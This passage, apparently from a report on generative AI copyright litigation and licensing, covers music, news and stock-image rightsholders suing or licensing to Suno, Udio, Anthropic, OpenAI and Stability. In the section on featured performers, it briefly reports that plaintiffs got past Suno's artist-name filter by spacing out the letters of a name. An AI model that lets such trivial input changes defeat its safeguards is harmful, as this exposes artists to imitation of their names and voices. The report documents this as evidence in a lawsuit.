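The labels were also what Galanter calls repeat players, because their trade body, the RIAA, had brought a similar case before. It sued Napster, the file-sharing service, in December 1999, six months after Napster's release, and the labels also took six months to sue Suno. The RIAA already had the staff, outside lawyers and legal theory, and its members had agreed on how to share the costs.

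Comparison with slower groups suggests that a standing organization and high statutory damages were the labels' most important advantages. Tony Justice, an independent country musician who owned copyrights, had the same kind of legal claim but no standing organization, and he filed proposed class actions against both companies a year after the labels sued. *Class Action Lawyers Fight for Indie Artists Exploited by Generative AI Training* (Boisvert, 2026) describes similar suits that had followed by July 2026. GEMA had both an organization and enforceable rights, but it still took 13 months to sue Suno. German law has no equivalent of the $150,000 a work available to the labels, so GEMA had less to gain from suing quickly. Before it sued anyone, it had also published a proposed license for AI companies in September 2024, asking for 30 percent of their net income.

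Music publishers fit the same pattern. They are also few, with registered works and an experienced trade body, and they sued Anthropic seven months after Claude's first release. Rights and organization together seem to have led to lawsuits within months in the United States, though the sample is only two closely related groups that share some parent companies.

### Why suing led to licenses

A label that only asks for a license has little leverage over a developer that has already copied the music and believes the copying was legal. A lawsuit makes it risky to continue without a license. It can also reveal what the developer used, which is how the number of recordings at issue grew from 560 to more than 60,000.

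If every recording in the second Suno case qualified for statutory damages, the total would be between $45 million, at $750 each, and about $9 billion, at $150,000 each. The 560 recordings in the first case could bring at most $84 million. Suno raised $400 million in June 2026 at a valuation of $5.4 billion, so the worst outcome could destroy the company. At the $3,000 per work that Anthropic paid in *Bartz*, the recordings in the second case would cost about $181 million. That is less than half of what Suno raised, so it could afford a settlement near that price.

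The labels have reasons to settle as well. If they lose on fair use, they will have no training licenses to sell, at least in the United States, and their cases will not reach that question before 2027. A settlement brings money immediately and some control over the product. Udio's licensed service, reportedly called Starstruck, will let fans make covers, remixes and new tracks from the work of artists who have opted in, and the rights holders will reportedly own the results. Each deal also gives the remaining plaintiffs more evidence of a licensing market.

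The majors' agreements with Klay show that a developer can get a license without being sued if it asks first. Suing seems to matter when the developer has already trained on the music and released a product, as Suno and Udio had. Even then it doesn't guarantee a deal, since Sony is still in court with both after 29 months. Green (2026), in *Humans 1, AI 0*, credits the piracy suits of the early 2000s against the file-sharing services Napster and Kazaa with creating the legal certainty that led to licensed streaming, though that took most of a decade and the labels' revenue fell sharply in the meantime.

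### Publishers against Anthropic

Universal's publishing arm, Concord and ABKCO sued Anthropic in October 2023 over song lyrics that Claude had learned and could reproduce. PayAuthors' *Music publishers ask Judge Lee to rule that Anthropic infringed lyrics* (2026) reports that on March 23, 2026 the publishers asked the court to rule without a trial that Anthropic had infringed the lyrics of 499 songs, both by training on them and in Claude's output. Anthropic replied in April that training was fair use and that users, not the company, cause any lyrics to appear, according to the filing quoted in PayAuthors' *Anthropic asks for summary judgment against the music publishers* (2026).

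The hearings gave forecasters little useful evidence because the judge's apparent view shifted between them. On October 21 the judge seemed receptive to Anthropic and suggested that "mash-up" lyrics might be fair use, according to Law360's *Anthropic's Lyric 'Mash Up' May Be Fair Use, Judge Says*. Nine days later the judge called the company's fair use arguments "slippery" and complained of not getting clear answers about which outputs were at issue, according to Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'*.

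The publishers sued Anthropic a second time after *Bartz* exposed the company's use of pirated books. They believed the pirated files included songbooks and sheet music, and they filed the new suit in January 2026 after they could not add that claim to their first case. The suit covers more than 20,000 songs and seeks $3 billion, the statutory maximum for 20,000 works. On November 4 a judge dismissed the claims against Anthropic and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, but allowed the publishers to amend them, according to Law360's *Anthropic And CEO Beat Lyric Infringement Claims, For Now*.

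In August 2026 Sony Music and Warner Chappell, Warner's publishing company, also sued Anthropic. They allege that it took lyrics and sheet music from websites and datasets and by cutting up and scanning printed copies, according to Law360's *Sony, Warner Music Sue Anthropic Over 'Brazen' IP Theft*. They sued almost three years after the first publishers did, though they faced the same product and owned the same kind of right. In the meantime they could watch the earlier case, and the *Bartz* settlement had put a price on pirated copies. Warner's recording business had licensed its catalog to Suno nine months before the suit. A corporate group can therefore sue one AI company and license its work to another, so a forecast has to specify the deployment as well as the group.

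Music companies can also take part in a case without suing. In November 2026 they filed a brief in the authors' and newspapers' litigation against OpenAI. *Music industry intervenes in Open AI’s big legal battle* (Cooke, 2026) links the filing to the fact that every American music suit against an AI company depends on fair use. A brief costs far less than a lawsuit and may influence a decision that affects all of those suits.

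### GEMA in Munich

GEMA chose a small number of famous songs and sued in the Munich Regional Court, which has a reputation for handling copyright cases quickly. It won there against OpenAI over song lyrics in November 2025, and that decision is under appeal. On July 31, 2026, the court ruled largely for GEMA against Suno over six songs, including "Forever Young", "Daddy Cool" and "Mambo No. 5". laut.de's *KI-Urteil* (2026) reports that Suno had admitted using "Forever Young" during development. The court barred Suno from copying the songs or training on them without permission, and ordered it to disclose what it earned from them. It has not yet set damages. The ruling is not final, and Suno said it was considering an appeal.

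The court found four infringements, according to a summary in The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026). Suno had copied the songs for training in the United States, the model had memorized them in Germany, Suno had offered that model to the public, and the outputs had reproduced the songs. The judges compared the model to an MP3 file, which also stores an imperfect copy. They held that GEMA could sue in Germany over copying in the United States, and they rejected the fair use defense after about 30 pages of analysis under American law.

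The case covered songs that users could get the model to reproduce, and the judges emphasized that Suno had taken them from YouTube by avoiding download restrictions. Green's reading, that the decision makes training without a license illegal, is therefore too broad. A developer that obtained its copies lawfully and whose model did not reproduce them would have a better defense. The decision still gives other European collecting societies a template. Denmark's Koda had already sued Suno in November 2025.

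GEMA's conduct fits the idea that rightsholders sue as a step toward licensing better than the labels' conduct does. GEMA published its price, then sued two companies that had not paid. After the Suno ruling, its chief executive, Tobias Holzmüller, said that AI providers must acquire licenses.

### Session players: the dispute that the licenses created

While the labels were only suing AI companies, session players had little reason to oppose them. Both wanted to stop unlicensed copying, and the players could let the labels pay for the case. Once Universal and Warner began selling licenses, players and labels had reason to disagree over who should get the money. The day after Universal settled with Udio, the Music Artists Coalition, a nonprofit, publicly asked what share artists would receive and how they would give consent. The American Federation of Musicians, which represents about 70,000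 players in the United States and Canada, sued Universal and Warner on June 5, 2026.

The union sued 30 months after Suno's release but only seven months after the first license. It did not sue Sony, which had not licensed either company. For this group, a forecaster would have needed to count from the labels' deal rather than the product's release.

The union's claim rests on the "new use" clause, Article 21 of the Sound Recording Labor Agreement, its contract with the major labels. If a label uses a recording made under the agreement since January 1954 for a purpose the agreement doesn't cover, it must notify the union and pay the players. The payment is what they would have earned under the relevant union contract if they had made the recording for that purpose. When an old recording goes into a film, for example, the film contract sets the rate. For a few uses, such as video games, the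 clause sets a percentage of licensing revenue instead.

No union contract sets a rate for training an AI model. The union argues that training is plainly a new use, so the labels owe payment and at least had to disclose which recordings they licensed. Universal calls the clause "a rate-conversion provision, not an open-ended royalty provision", and says it applies only where another union agreement already sets a rate. Music Business Worldwide's *US musicians’ union files amended lawsuit against Universal and Warner* also quotes Warner as accusing the union of trying to put "a judicial thumb on the negotiation scales".

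Warner's objection suggests why the suit may be worth bringing even if the union loses. The two sides are negotiating the next version of the agreement, and AI is the central issue. If Judge Edgardo Ramos lets the case proceed, the labels may have to disclose their AI contracts, and the union would know how much money it is bargaining over. Ramos was still considering the labels' motions to dismiss in mid-September (Houghton, 2026, *AFM Union Battles UMG and Warner Over AI Licensing Payouts*). If he grants them, the players will have to negotiate AI terms from scratch.

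The union began a public campaign on October 20, two weeks before negotiations were to resume on November 3. Labor Heritage Foundation's *‘Human Made, Human Paid’* (2026) lists the union's demands as the right to approve or refuse AI training, credit, and payment from the labels' licensing deals. The union also tries to embarrass the labels by quoting their 2024 accusations that Suno and Udio harmed human artists. The campaign fits McAdam's account of how established organizations mobilize their members.

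### Featured performers: claims a label cannot sell

Four musicians, led by the songwriter Jason Isbell and David Lowery of the band Camper Van Beethoven, filed a proposed class action against Suno on August 31, 2026. They sued under the right of publicity and stress that their claims do not depend on copyright. They say that typing Isbell's name into Suno produced an Americana song called "Paper Bell" in a voice similar to his. The plaintiffs got around Suno's filters on artists' names by putting spaces between the letters of "michael jackson", according to Stereogum's *Jason Isbell, David Lowery, & More Sue Suno* (2026).

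Some of these performers may also have copyright claims, since many musicians own some of their songs or recordings. The advantage of publicity rights is that a label generally can't license them away by licensing a recording. Suno says it trained v6 only on licensed music from Warner, the music company BMG and the distributor Believe. If so, a copyright claim over v6 is weaker, but the complaint about Isbell's name and voice is as strong as before, so a licensing deal can end a label's opposition to Suno without ending the performers'.

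Sixteen plaintiffs, including the Chicks and the estates of Willie Colón and Sam Moore, joined the original four on November 24. The suit now relies on the laws of 14 states and Puerto Rico and on an Illinois law about biometric data such as voiceprints, which lets people collect $1,000 or $5,000 without proving a loss. The new plaintiffs live in states where Suno had argued that the original four could not sue. Suno says that its current models turn artists' names into general musical descriptions.

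The judge's November 25 denial of Suno's motion to dismiss probably means little, because the motion attacked a complaint that the plaintiffs had just replaced, and Suno can file a new motion. Houghton (2026), in *16 Artists Join Suno Class Action As Judge Denies Dismissal*, treats the denial as a boost to the case.

Olson's theory would not predict this suit, because the proposed class could number in the millions and no member has a large stake. Class action lawyers solve part of that problem, and so does Lowery, who led an earlier class action against Spotify over unpaid songwriting royalties that settled for about $43 million. He also founded The Trichordist, an artists' rights blog that has backed the union's campaign. Wilson would call Lowery a political entrepreneur, and a forecaster could have identified him as a likely plaintiff years earlier. But performers are not united; Mary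 J. Blige, for example, appeared in a Suno commercial.

*Elvis & Eminem v. Suno* (Hetzscholdt, 2026) describes two suits that allege copyright infringement and bypassing of technical protections. The Elvis suit also claims that Suno replicated the singer's voice and likeness.

### The recording ban of 1942–44

The American Federation of Musicians faced a similar conflict in the 1930s, when radio stations and jukebox owners increasingly replaced live bands with records. The players on those records usually received only their original session fee. The union complained about "canned music" for more than a decade before it acted nationally, although its Chicago branch, then led by James Petrillo, tried a local recording ban in 1937. The national union, by then with Petrillo as president, ordered its members to stop making records from August 1, 1942, the day after its licenses with the record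 companies expired.

The companies used several weeks' notice to stockpile recordings. They also kept recording singers, who were not members of the union, with vocal groups in place of bands. Decca, which had a smaller back catalog to rely on, gave in first, signing in September 1943. Capitol followed in October. Columbia and RCA Victor held out until November 1944, more than 27 months after the ban began. By then the union had defied the National War Labor Board and turned down a personal request from President Roosevelt.

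The union won a royalty on each record sold, which went into a fund that paid musicians to give free public concerts. In 1947 the Taft-Hartley Act barred employers from paying into funds that unions controlled alone. The union then called a second recording ban, which lasted for most of 1948 and ended with an independent trustee in charge of the money.

In both periods the union went after the record companies, although someone else was replacing its members. It had contracts with the labels but not with jukebox owners or Suno. The timing also depended more on those contracts than on the technology, since radio had been playing records for about 20 years before the ban. The union dates its first new-use clauses, the kind of protection it is now suing under, to the 1940s as well.

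A strike would give the union less leverage today. Withholding labor hurt companies that needed new records every month, though the two largest still survived for more than two years on stockpiles and old recordings. An AI developer can train on a back catalog without new sessions, and producers can replace many session players with software. The American Federation of Musicians' *Human Made Human Paid* campaign lists a lawsuit, cooperation with other unions and contract talks among its actions, but no strike.

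## News publishers: lawsuits and licenses side by side

News publishers usually own the articles that AI companies copy, unlike session players, whose union had to sue over a contract because they don't own the recordings they play on. Nearly all news publishers faced the same deployment when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, but they responded in opposite ways. In July 2023 the Associated Press, the American news agency, licensed part of its archive to OpenAI. In December 2023 Axel Springer, the German owner of Politico and Business Insider, signed a three-year license with OpenAI, and later that month The New York Times sued OpenAI and its partner Microsoft. Fortune (2023) described the suit as the first of its kind by a major media organization.

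### The two columns

The main lawsuits and licensing deals appear below by date. They come from a tracker by Press Gazette, a British trade publication, and from Everything-PR's *Publisher AI Licensing Deals* (2026), maintained by a public relations firm. The license values come mostly from press reports that the companies have not confirmed. Perplexity and Brave run AI search tools, and Cohere is a Canadian AI developer.

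| Date | Sued | Licensed |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | | Associated Press to OpenAI |
| December 2023 | New York Times v. OpenAI and Microsoft | Axel Springer to OpenAI (about $13 million a year) |
| February 2024 | The Intercept, Raw Story and AlterNet v. OpenAI | |
| April 2024 | Daily News and seven sister papers v. OpenAI and Microsoft | Financial Times to OpenAI ($5–10 million a year) |
| May 2024 | | News Corp to OpenAI (over $250 million for five years) |
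| June 2024 | Center for Investigative Reporting v. OpenAI and Microsoft | Time to OpenAI |
| October 2024 | News Corp v. Perplexity | Hearst to OpenAI |
| November 2024 | Canadian publishers v. OpenAI | |
| February 2025 | Fourteen publishers v. Cohere | The Guardian and Schibsted to OpenAI |
| April 2025 | Ziff Davis v. OpenAI | Washington Post to OpenAI |
| May 2025 | | New York Times to Amazon ($20–25 million a year) |
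| November 2025 | Nine MediaNews papers v. OpenAI and Microsoft (over $10 billion sought); US News & World Report v. OpenAI | |
| December 2025 | New York Times and Chicago Tribune v. Perplexity | CNN, Fox News, USA Today Co. and others to Meta |
| March 2026 | Encyclopedia Britannica v. OpenAI | News Corp to Meta (up to $50 million a year) |
| May 2026 | CNN v. Perplexity | Folha, a Brazilian paper, to OpenAI, ending its 2025 suit |
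| June 2026 | Over 30 local publishers v. OpenAI and Microsoft | |
| September 2026 | Seattle Times and Newsday v. OpenAI and Microsoft | Publisher of The Times of India (about $5 million a year) and Indian Express (about $3 million) to OpenAI |
| October 2026 | USA Today Co. v. OpenAI ($250 million sought) | Over 400 publications in Google's paid pilot |
| November 2026 | New York Times and three other papers v. Brave | Groupe Figaro to OpenAI |

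Press Gazette had recorded 23 suits or formal legal threats and 41 deals by the end of May 2026, including a few by image agencies and platforms such as Reddit. Everything-PR lists six more suits and ten more deals since then, for a total of roughly 30 suits and 50 deals. Licensing is far more common than suing when counted by publisher, because one deal can cover many publishers. One listed deal covers more than 500 publications that joined ProRata, a startup that shares revenue with them. Brown's *Platforms and Publishers* (2025) reports 100 deals involving 704 news brands by February 2025. Nieman Lab's *Dow Jones negotiates AI usage agreements with nearly 4,000 news publishers* (2024) covers a still larger group, whose content Dow Jones, a News Corp company, offers through its research tool Factiva.

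Most publishers have probably neither sued nor signed a license. The Columbia Journalism Review's *Lawsuit or License?* (2025) judged that the vast majority lack the means for a lawsuit or a formal deal. Many took the cheaper step of blocking crawlers, the software that collects web pages. By the end of 2023, 48 percent of the most widely used news sites in ten countries were blocking OpenAI's crawler, according to Reuters Institute research that PPC Land found cited in OpenAI's court papers. Blocking requires no cooperation with other publishers, so it is adaptation rather than mobilization.

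### What separates plaintiffs from licensees

The same company often licenses to one AI company while suing another. Everything-PR names five that do: News Corp, The New York Times, USA Today Co., CNN and Reddit. The Guardian joined the suit against Cohere on February 13, 2025 and announced its license to OpenAI the next day. By then six of the 14 plaintiffs in the Cohere case belonged to groups with OpenAI deals. As with the music companies, a forecast has to specify the developer as well as the group.

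A publisher's size is a better predictor of whether it acts than of whether it sues or signs a license. The Times and News Corp are both large, but the Times sued and News Corp signed a license. Two of the earliest plaintiffs, The Intercept and the nonprofit Center for Investigative Reporting, are small. Sources of income don't separate the publishers that sued from those that licensed either. The Times has more than 12 million subscribers, but the Financial Times, which also has a paywall, signed a license. Among publishers that rely heavily on advertising, Ziff Davis, which owns CNET and IGN, sued, while Dotdash Meredith, which owns People, signed a license.

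Ownership predicts lawsuits well for one group of papers. The investment firm Alden Global Capital controls the Daily News and its seven sister papers, as well as the nine MediaNews papers that sued in 2025. The first eight sued a day after the Financial Times deal became public, as CJR noted at the time. All 17 acted on the decisions of one owner, so a forecaster should count them as one or two responses. News Corp's papers also have a single owner, but News Corp licenses content to OpenAI and Meta and sues Perplexity and Brave.

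AI search has hurt publishers by answering readers' questions without sending them to the source. In their court papers, the Times and its co-plaintiffs cite an estimate that Google collected two pages for each visitor it sent to a site in 2015 and 18 by June 2025. The figure for OpenAI was 1,500. Losing traffic can make a publisher angrier, but it can also make it need money sooner. Penske Media, the owner of Variety and Rolling Stone, sued Google in September 2025 and said its income from shopping links had fallen by more than a third, while Condé Nast's chief executive, Roger Lynch, gave lost search traffic as a reason to sign with OpenAI.

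Failed talks come closest to distinguishing the publishers that sued from those that signed licenses. The Times negotiated with OpenAI for nine months before suing. OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit* describes those talks as good-faith and the suit as a surprise. CNN says it tried to reach terms with Perplexity in 2025, and the Danish publishers' joint body, DPCMO, sued after OpenAI declined to work with a government-appointed mediator. The pattern is partly true by definition, because a publisher that reaches a deal rarely sues the same company. Outsiders also tend to learn about failed talks only from the lawsuit. Some plaintiffs had no talks before suing. The Center for Investigative Reporting said the companies it sued never asked for permission or offered to pay.

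The wish to set a precedent is harder to test, because plaintiffs have reason to claim they are acting on principle. A publisher that cared mainly about setting a precedent would refuse to settle. The Times asked for the destruction of all models trained on its work, but it has licensed the same journalism to Amazon. The New York Times' *Redlined Third Amended Complaint* (2026) also describes the aim of the earlier negotiations as "fair value". Folha demanded the destruction of OpenAI's models too, then settled for a commercial deal nine months later. Robert Thomson, News Corp's chief executive, told CNBC in November 2026 that "principled companies want to have an agreement" and that News Corp would sue the others.

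### The arithmetic of an offer

A publisher that cares only about money should sue when

p × (A + F) − C > O

where p is the chance of winning or forcing a settlement, A is the award, F is the extra license income that would follow a win, C is the cost of the suit, and O is the value of the developer's present offer. The formula assumes that accepting the offer means giving up the claim. The figures below are invented, with p at 30 percent throughout.

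| | National paper | Local publisher alone | Local publisher, one of 30 sharing costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Award if it wins (A) | $100 million | $2 million | $2 million |
| Extra licenses after a win (F) | $50 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| Its cost (C) | $10 million | $10 million | $333,000 |
| Expected value of suing | $35 million | −$9.1 million | $567,000 |
| Present offer (O) | $15 million | None | None |
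| Best choice | Sue | Do nothing | Sue |

The national paper would sign if the developer raised its offer above $35 million. OpenAI was reportedly offering publishers $1 million to $5 million a year in 2024, and News Corp got more than ten times the top of that range. With the same odds of winning and the same legal costs as the national paper, News Corp would have needed a win worth more than $867 million to justify turning down $250 million.

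Slow litigation also gives publishers a reason to sign licenses. Lynch warned Congress that many media companies could fail before the courts settled the question, and three years after the Times sued, no judge has ruled on fair use in its case. A publisher short of cash should therefore value a possible award at much less than its full amount. The Times can afford to wait because its revenue has grown since ChatGPT appeared.

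The size of the award depends partly on whether the court counts each article or each daily issue as one work. The Times asserts rights in 6,030,928 articles published between 1928 and 2024. At the statutory minimum of $750 per work, it would collect about $4.5 billion if damages run per article, as the publishers have asked the court to rule. Counting by daily issue would leave roughly 35,000 works and a minimum of about $27 million, little more than one year of Amazon's payments. An outsider who got every other term right could therefore still misjudge the suit's value by a factor of 170. Both totals assume that every work qualifies, and OpenAI disputes the ownership and registration of millions of articles across the news cases.

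Publishers that sue late spend less. When USA Today Co. filed in October 2026, the court added its case to the existing group and put it on hold until there are rulings in other cases. The company can preserve its claim while the Times pays for most of the evidence and argument.

The three-year limit on copyright suits probably also affected the timing. MediaNews and US News sued on November 26, 2025, four days before ChatGPT's third anniversary. A publisher could argue that it learned of the copying later, but it would struggle to claim ignorance after the Times's widely reported suit of December 27, 2023. The local publishers, the Seattle Times, Newsday and USA Today Co. all sued OpenAI in the seven months before the third anniversary of that suit, December 27, 2026. The *Bartz* settlement may explain some of these suits instead. Still, a forecaster could have identified both anniversaries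 in 2023.

### The New York Times case in late 2026

Judge Sidney Stein in Manhattan is hearing the Times's case together with those of the Daily News papers, Ziff Davis, the Center for Investigative Reporting and The Intercept. On September 4, 2026, both sides asked Stein for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial on points where the important facts are undisputed. They answered each other's motions on October 23. As of November 2, they were still waiting for a decision (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*).

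OpenAI's main factual argument is that ChatGPT almost never reproduces articles. Its expert searched 20 million user conversations and found 24 verbatim passages, a rate of 0.00012 percent. The publishers' experts found rates from 0.00011 percent for the Times and Daily News papers down to 0.000002 percent for The Intercept. In a separate test, prompts about 710 randomly chosen articles produced more than 68,000 answers and no copying. OpenAI also tried to force copying from 19 articles with more than 9,400 prompts, and extracted an average of 2.3 percent of each. OpenAI says the publishers' experts used more than 250 million prompts and got partial copies of fewer than 2.6 percent of the works.

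These results make it hard to argue that people use ChatGPT to read Times articles for free. They matter less to the publishers' other objections, which concern the copies OpenAI made for training, whatever the model later produces, and answers that replace a visit to a publisher's site without quoting anything. The rate is also low partly because it is measured against a huge number of conversations. At 0.00012 percent, a billion conversations would contain about 1,200 verbatim passages.

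The publishers use the companies' own words to argue market harm. *Unsealed OpenAI emails bolster NYT copyright case* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) describes messages in which Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, called AI products "largely substitutive" and an "existential threat" to publishers. The publishers also calculate that generating a million 500-word news-style articles would cost about $6,800. OpenAI's economist, Avi Goldfarb, studied individual users and found that adopting ChatGPT did not change how often they visited the plaintiffs' sites. Redactions hide much of the traffic data, so outsiders can't weigh these claims properly.

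Another dispute concerns publishers that stayed quiet. OpenAI announced in March 2023 that websites could block its browsing tool by adding two lines to a text file. Times employees discussed the announcement within days, but the paper took about a year to block the tool. OpenAI argues that the delay amounted to permission. The publishers reply that copyright owners don't have to opt out, and that they objected through their terms of use, their blocking and their lawsuits, according to PayAuthors' *News publishers ask the court to deny OpenAI and Microsoft summary judgment* (2026). If Stein accepts OpenAI's argument, some publishers will lose part of their claim because they did nothing.

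Each side has also attacked the other's handling of evidence. In July, news plaintiffs asked for sanctions against OpenAI, accusing it of hiding evidence (Stanciuc, 2026, *News outlets ask judge to sanction OpenAI in copyright case*). In October, the publishers withdrew a study after OpenAI showed that their lawyers had paid for it without saying so.

On September 1, the Department of Justice sided with OpenAI in its *Statement of Interest of the United States* (2026). The department argues that training on text is highly transformative and that courts should judge it separately from what a model later writes. It rejects Judge Chhabria's theory that large amounts of machine-written work can count as market harm even if the work copies nothing. By that logic, it argues, Joan Didion would have owed Hemingway money for typing out his stories as a teenager to learn how the sentences worked. It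 adds that licensing fees would favor the richest AI companies and established media, and that a ruling against training would weaken national security.

The statement does not bind Stein, and the news plaintiffs told the court that it deserves "no weight at all". PayAuthors' *News publishers ask the court to give the Justice Department's fair-use statement* (2026) summarizes their reasons: the government wrote it before seeing the evidence, ignored the Copyright Office's 2025 report on AI training, and overlooked the licenses that developers already buy. In terms of political opportunity, the statement showed publishers they had lost a possible ally. The Seattle Times and Newsday still sued three days later, although lawyers had presumably prepared that case well before the statement.

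Losing on training would not end news licensing for publishers. The Justice Department itself notes that they could still sell access to live, paywalled or proprietary material, and many recent deals are of this kind. Le Monde's license to Perplexity covers answers with links and excludes training. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, argued in its own filing that training was probably fair use but that fetching pages and reproducing them in answers probably was not. If Stein ruled for OpenAI on training but left publishers with a strong claim over live retrieval, the next suits would concentrate on AI search.

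### Do large AI companies buy licenses to burden small ones?

OpenAI insists that training needs no permission, yet it has paid more than 20 publishers. The legal scholars Mark Lemley and Jacob Noti-Victor explain this as "anticompetitive acquiescence". Each deal is evidence of a licensing market, so enough deals could persuade courts to require every AI developer to buy licenses, which OpenAI and Amazon could afford but a startup could not.

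Shishene Jing, who investigated the AI industry for the Federal Trade Commission, replies that a rule burdens a startup only if someone enforces it. Suing a four-person company costs about as much as suing OpenAI, because both suits need much the same engineer testimony and expert analysis. In the formula above, A is then the amount the defendant can pay. A 30 percent chance of collecting $100 million justifies a $10 million suit, but a 30 percent chance of $2 million does not. Jing adds that a newspaper suing a tiny startup looks like a bully. Content owners have mostly sued OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google, Anthropic and other well-funded firms, which supports this view. Research on patent suits has likewise found plaintiffs pursuing companies with cash.

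Jing concedes that the risk of a lawsuit might scare off a startup's investors, but thinks informed investors will notice that small firms rarely get sued. Jing also doubts that any copyright owner would want to set a landmark precedent against a company that folded during the case. Thomson Reuters set such a precedent in its suit against Ross, but damages may have mattered less to it than stopping a competitor. Jing's argument applies better to publishers that want payment than to owners that want to stop a competitor.

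A different weakness of Lemley and Noti-Victor's theory is that the largest AI companies also face the most potential liability for past copying. If licenses became mandatory, OpenAI would face claims over as many as 10.8 million works in the news cases alone, and the publishers already cite its licensing deals against it. The theory might still describe a company with little past liability, but the simpler explanation for OpenAI's deals is that it wants current news and fewer lawsuits.

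Jing's reasoning would change if publishers formed collective bodies that could sell standard licenses and bring standard claims cheaply, because small AI firms could then become worthwhile targets. Such bodies are already forming. The Reuters Institute, a research center at Oxford, reports that some publishers have chosen to bargain jointly instead of signing or suing alone.

### Local papers, freelancers and newsroom unions

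Local publishers have found it hard to act together. Ingram's *Deal or no deal* recounts how IAC, then the owner of Dotdash Meredith, tried to build a bargaining coalition even among larger publishers, and how it collapsed over their conflicting business interests. Olson's theory would predict that thousands of small papers would struggle to organize, and outside the Alden group most of them did nothing visible for more than three years. Then, in June 2026, 43 months after ChatGPT's release, more than 30 publishers with nearly 400 local titles sued OpenAI and Microsoft together. *400 newspapers sue OpenAI and Microsoft over AI* (Constantin, 2026) describes a complaint about unpaid copying much like the one the Times filed in 2023, and by then the Times had already done the expensive work of building the case.

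Smaller publishers can also license their work through their trade body, the News/Media Alliance, which has about 2,200 members. It has negotiated licenses with ProRata and the image-generation company Bria that any member may join. These deals cost a member almost nothing, but payment depends on how often the products use its work, and both buyers are far smaller than OpenAI.

In October 2024 OpenAI and Microsoft funded AI fellowships at five newsrooms, including Newsday and the Seattle Times, through the Lenfest Institute, a journalism nonprofit. Both papers sued the two companies 23 months later, according to *Seattle Times and Newsday join publisher AI lawsuits against OpenAI, Microsoft* (Abu-Fadel, 2026). A grant is evidently a weak sign that a publisher won't sue.

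Other small publishers don't know whether they have a claim. Alan Shimel runs Techstrong, a technology publisher that no AI company has ever paid for training on its articles. In *Does Copyright Law Lose to National Security?* (2026), he writes that developers disclose too little for a publisher like Techstrong to tell whether they used its work.

Freelancers appear in neither column.

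## Stock images: agencies, photographers and illustrators

Freelance writers have stayed out of the news litigation. Freelancers also supply most of the pictures in stock image libraries. A stock agency collects their photographs and illustrations, sells permission to use them, and keeps part of each fee. Two of the largest agencies, Getty Images and Shutterstock, gained a competitor in August 2022, when the London company Stability AI released Stable Diffusion, a free program that generates images from written descriptions. Getty sued Stability five months later, while Shutterstock was already selling pictures to train such programs. Most of the agencies' contributors took no visible action, but three illustrators with no agency behind them sued Stability in the same month as Getty.

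### Two agencies with different rights

Getty sued Stability in the High Court in London in January 2023 and in a federal court in Delaware that February. According to Chambers' *Copyright and AI remain in focus for 2026*, Getty alleged in the English suit that Stability had infringed copyright in millions of training images, as well as Getty's database rights and trade marks. In the American complaint, Getty alleged that Stability had copied more than 12 million photographs.

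Shutterstock started selling datasets, which are bundles of pictures with captions and keywords, in July 2021. It announced a partnership with OpenAI in October 2022 and a six-year agreement to supply OpenAI with training data in July 2023 (Shutterstock, 2023).

The agencies' contracts probably explain more of this difference than their opinions of AI do. In the United States, only a copyright's owner or exclusive licensee can sue for infringement. Shutterstock's contributors generally keep their copyright and give the company a nonexclusive license, so it could not sue over most of its library. Getty owns some of its pictures and holds exclusive licenses to many more.

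Getty and Shutterstock also had different things to lose. Getty charges high prices for pictures that customers can't get elsewhere, including news and sport. Early versions of Stable Diffusion sometimes generated images with a garbled Getty watermark. Shutterstock sells huge numbers of generic pictures cheaply, and a generator can easily replace a photo of a handshake or a salad. Beating one developer in court would not have brought back customers who had switched to generators, whereas fees for the use of its pictures in training were new income.

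Getty never opposed licensing to AI companies. When it sued Stability, it said that it had already licensed pictures for AI training and that Stability had not asked for a license. In September 2023 it launched its own image generator, which it built with the chipmaker Nvidia and trained only on Getty's library, and it promised to share revenue with contributors. It licensed pictures to Perplexity in October 2025 and to OpenAI in June 2026. The OpenAI deal covers display of Getty's pictures. Gould (2026), in *Why is the world's largest image library partnering with OpenAI?*, asks what such deals mean for the fair treatment of artists. By then both Getty and Shutterstock were selling to OpenAI. A forecaster who in 2023 had classified Getty as a firm that sues and Shutterstock as one that licenses would have been right about each firm's first response but would have overestimated how much they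 would continue to differ.

### Getty's case against Stability

Getty lost most of its English case because of where the model was trained. Hogan Lovells' *Getty Images (US) Inc v. Stability AI Ltd* explains that Getty accepted it had no evidence of training in the United Kingdom. Getty dropped its claims over training and over the model's output, which also ended its database claim. It did this only at the end of the trial, after paying to argue the claims in full.

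Getty's remaining copyright claim relied on a British law against importing or distributing an "infringing copy" made abroad, if the importer knows or should know what it is. Getty argued that Stable Diffusion's weights, the numbers a model learns in training, were such a copy, because making them in Britain would have infringed its copyright. On November 4, 2025, Mrs Justice Joanna Smith rejected this because the weights do not store the photographs. She did find some trade mark infringement in the model's outputs, but Faegre Drinker's *First Major Judgment on How UK Copyright Law Applies to Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes the infringement as limited and historic. Judges in Munich later took nearly the opposite view when they compared Suno's model to an MP3 file, although they had evidence that the model could reproduce particular songs.

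Smith gave Getty permission to appeal on December 16, 2025, but refused Stability permission to appeal the trade mark finding, according to Mondaq's *Getty granted permission to appeal secondary copyright infringement findings*. Her order also recorded that Getty had abandoned the training claims, so that nobody could later suggest the court had decided them. Getty was due to argue its appeal in November 2026. Even a win for Getty would leave much of British law on AI unsettled, as Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions* points out.

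The American court can still rule on whether training infringes copyright. Stability disputed the Delaware court's jurisdiction, so Getty dropped the case there and refiled in Northern California in August 2025. No decision had come by the time of the English judgment, according to Mondaq's *Getty fails in the UK courts in its (secondary) copyright infringement claims*. Getty's chief executive, Craig Peters, said in 2025 that the company was spending millions of dollars on this one dispute and could not pursue every infringement. If an agency of that size can afford to fight only one developer at a time, each agency will probably file few suits, even where many developers have copied its pictures.

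### What licensing earned Shutterstock

Selling data paid well at first. In the third quarter of 2023, Shutterstock earned $45.5 million from data partnerships, up from $1.5 million a year earlier. The figures below come from Shutterstock's own reports, and those from 2025 onward slightly overstate data sales compared with 2023 because they also include its distribution and services businesses.

| Period | Data revenue | Change from a year earlier |
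|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $104 million | More than fivefold |
| 2025 | $203.3 million | Up 16% |
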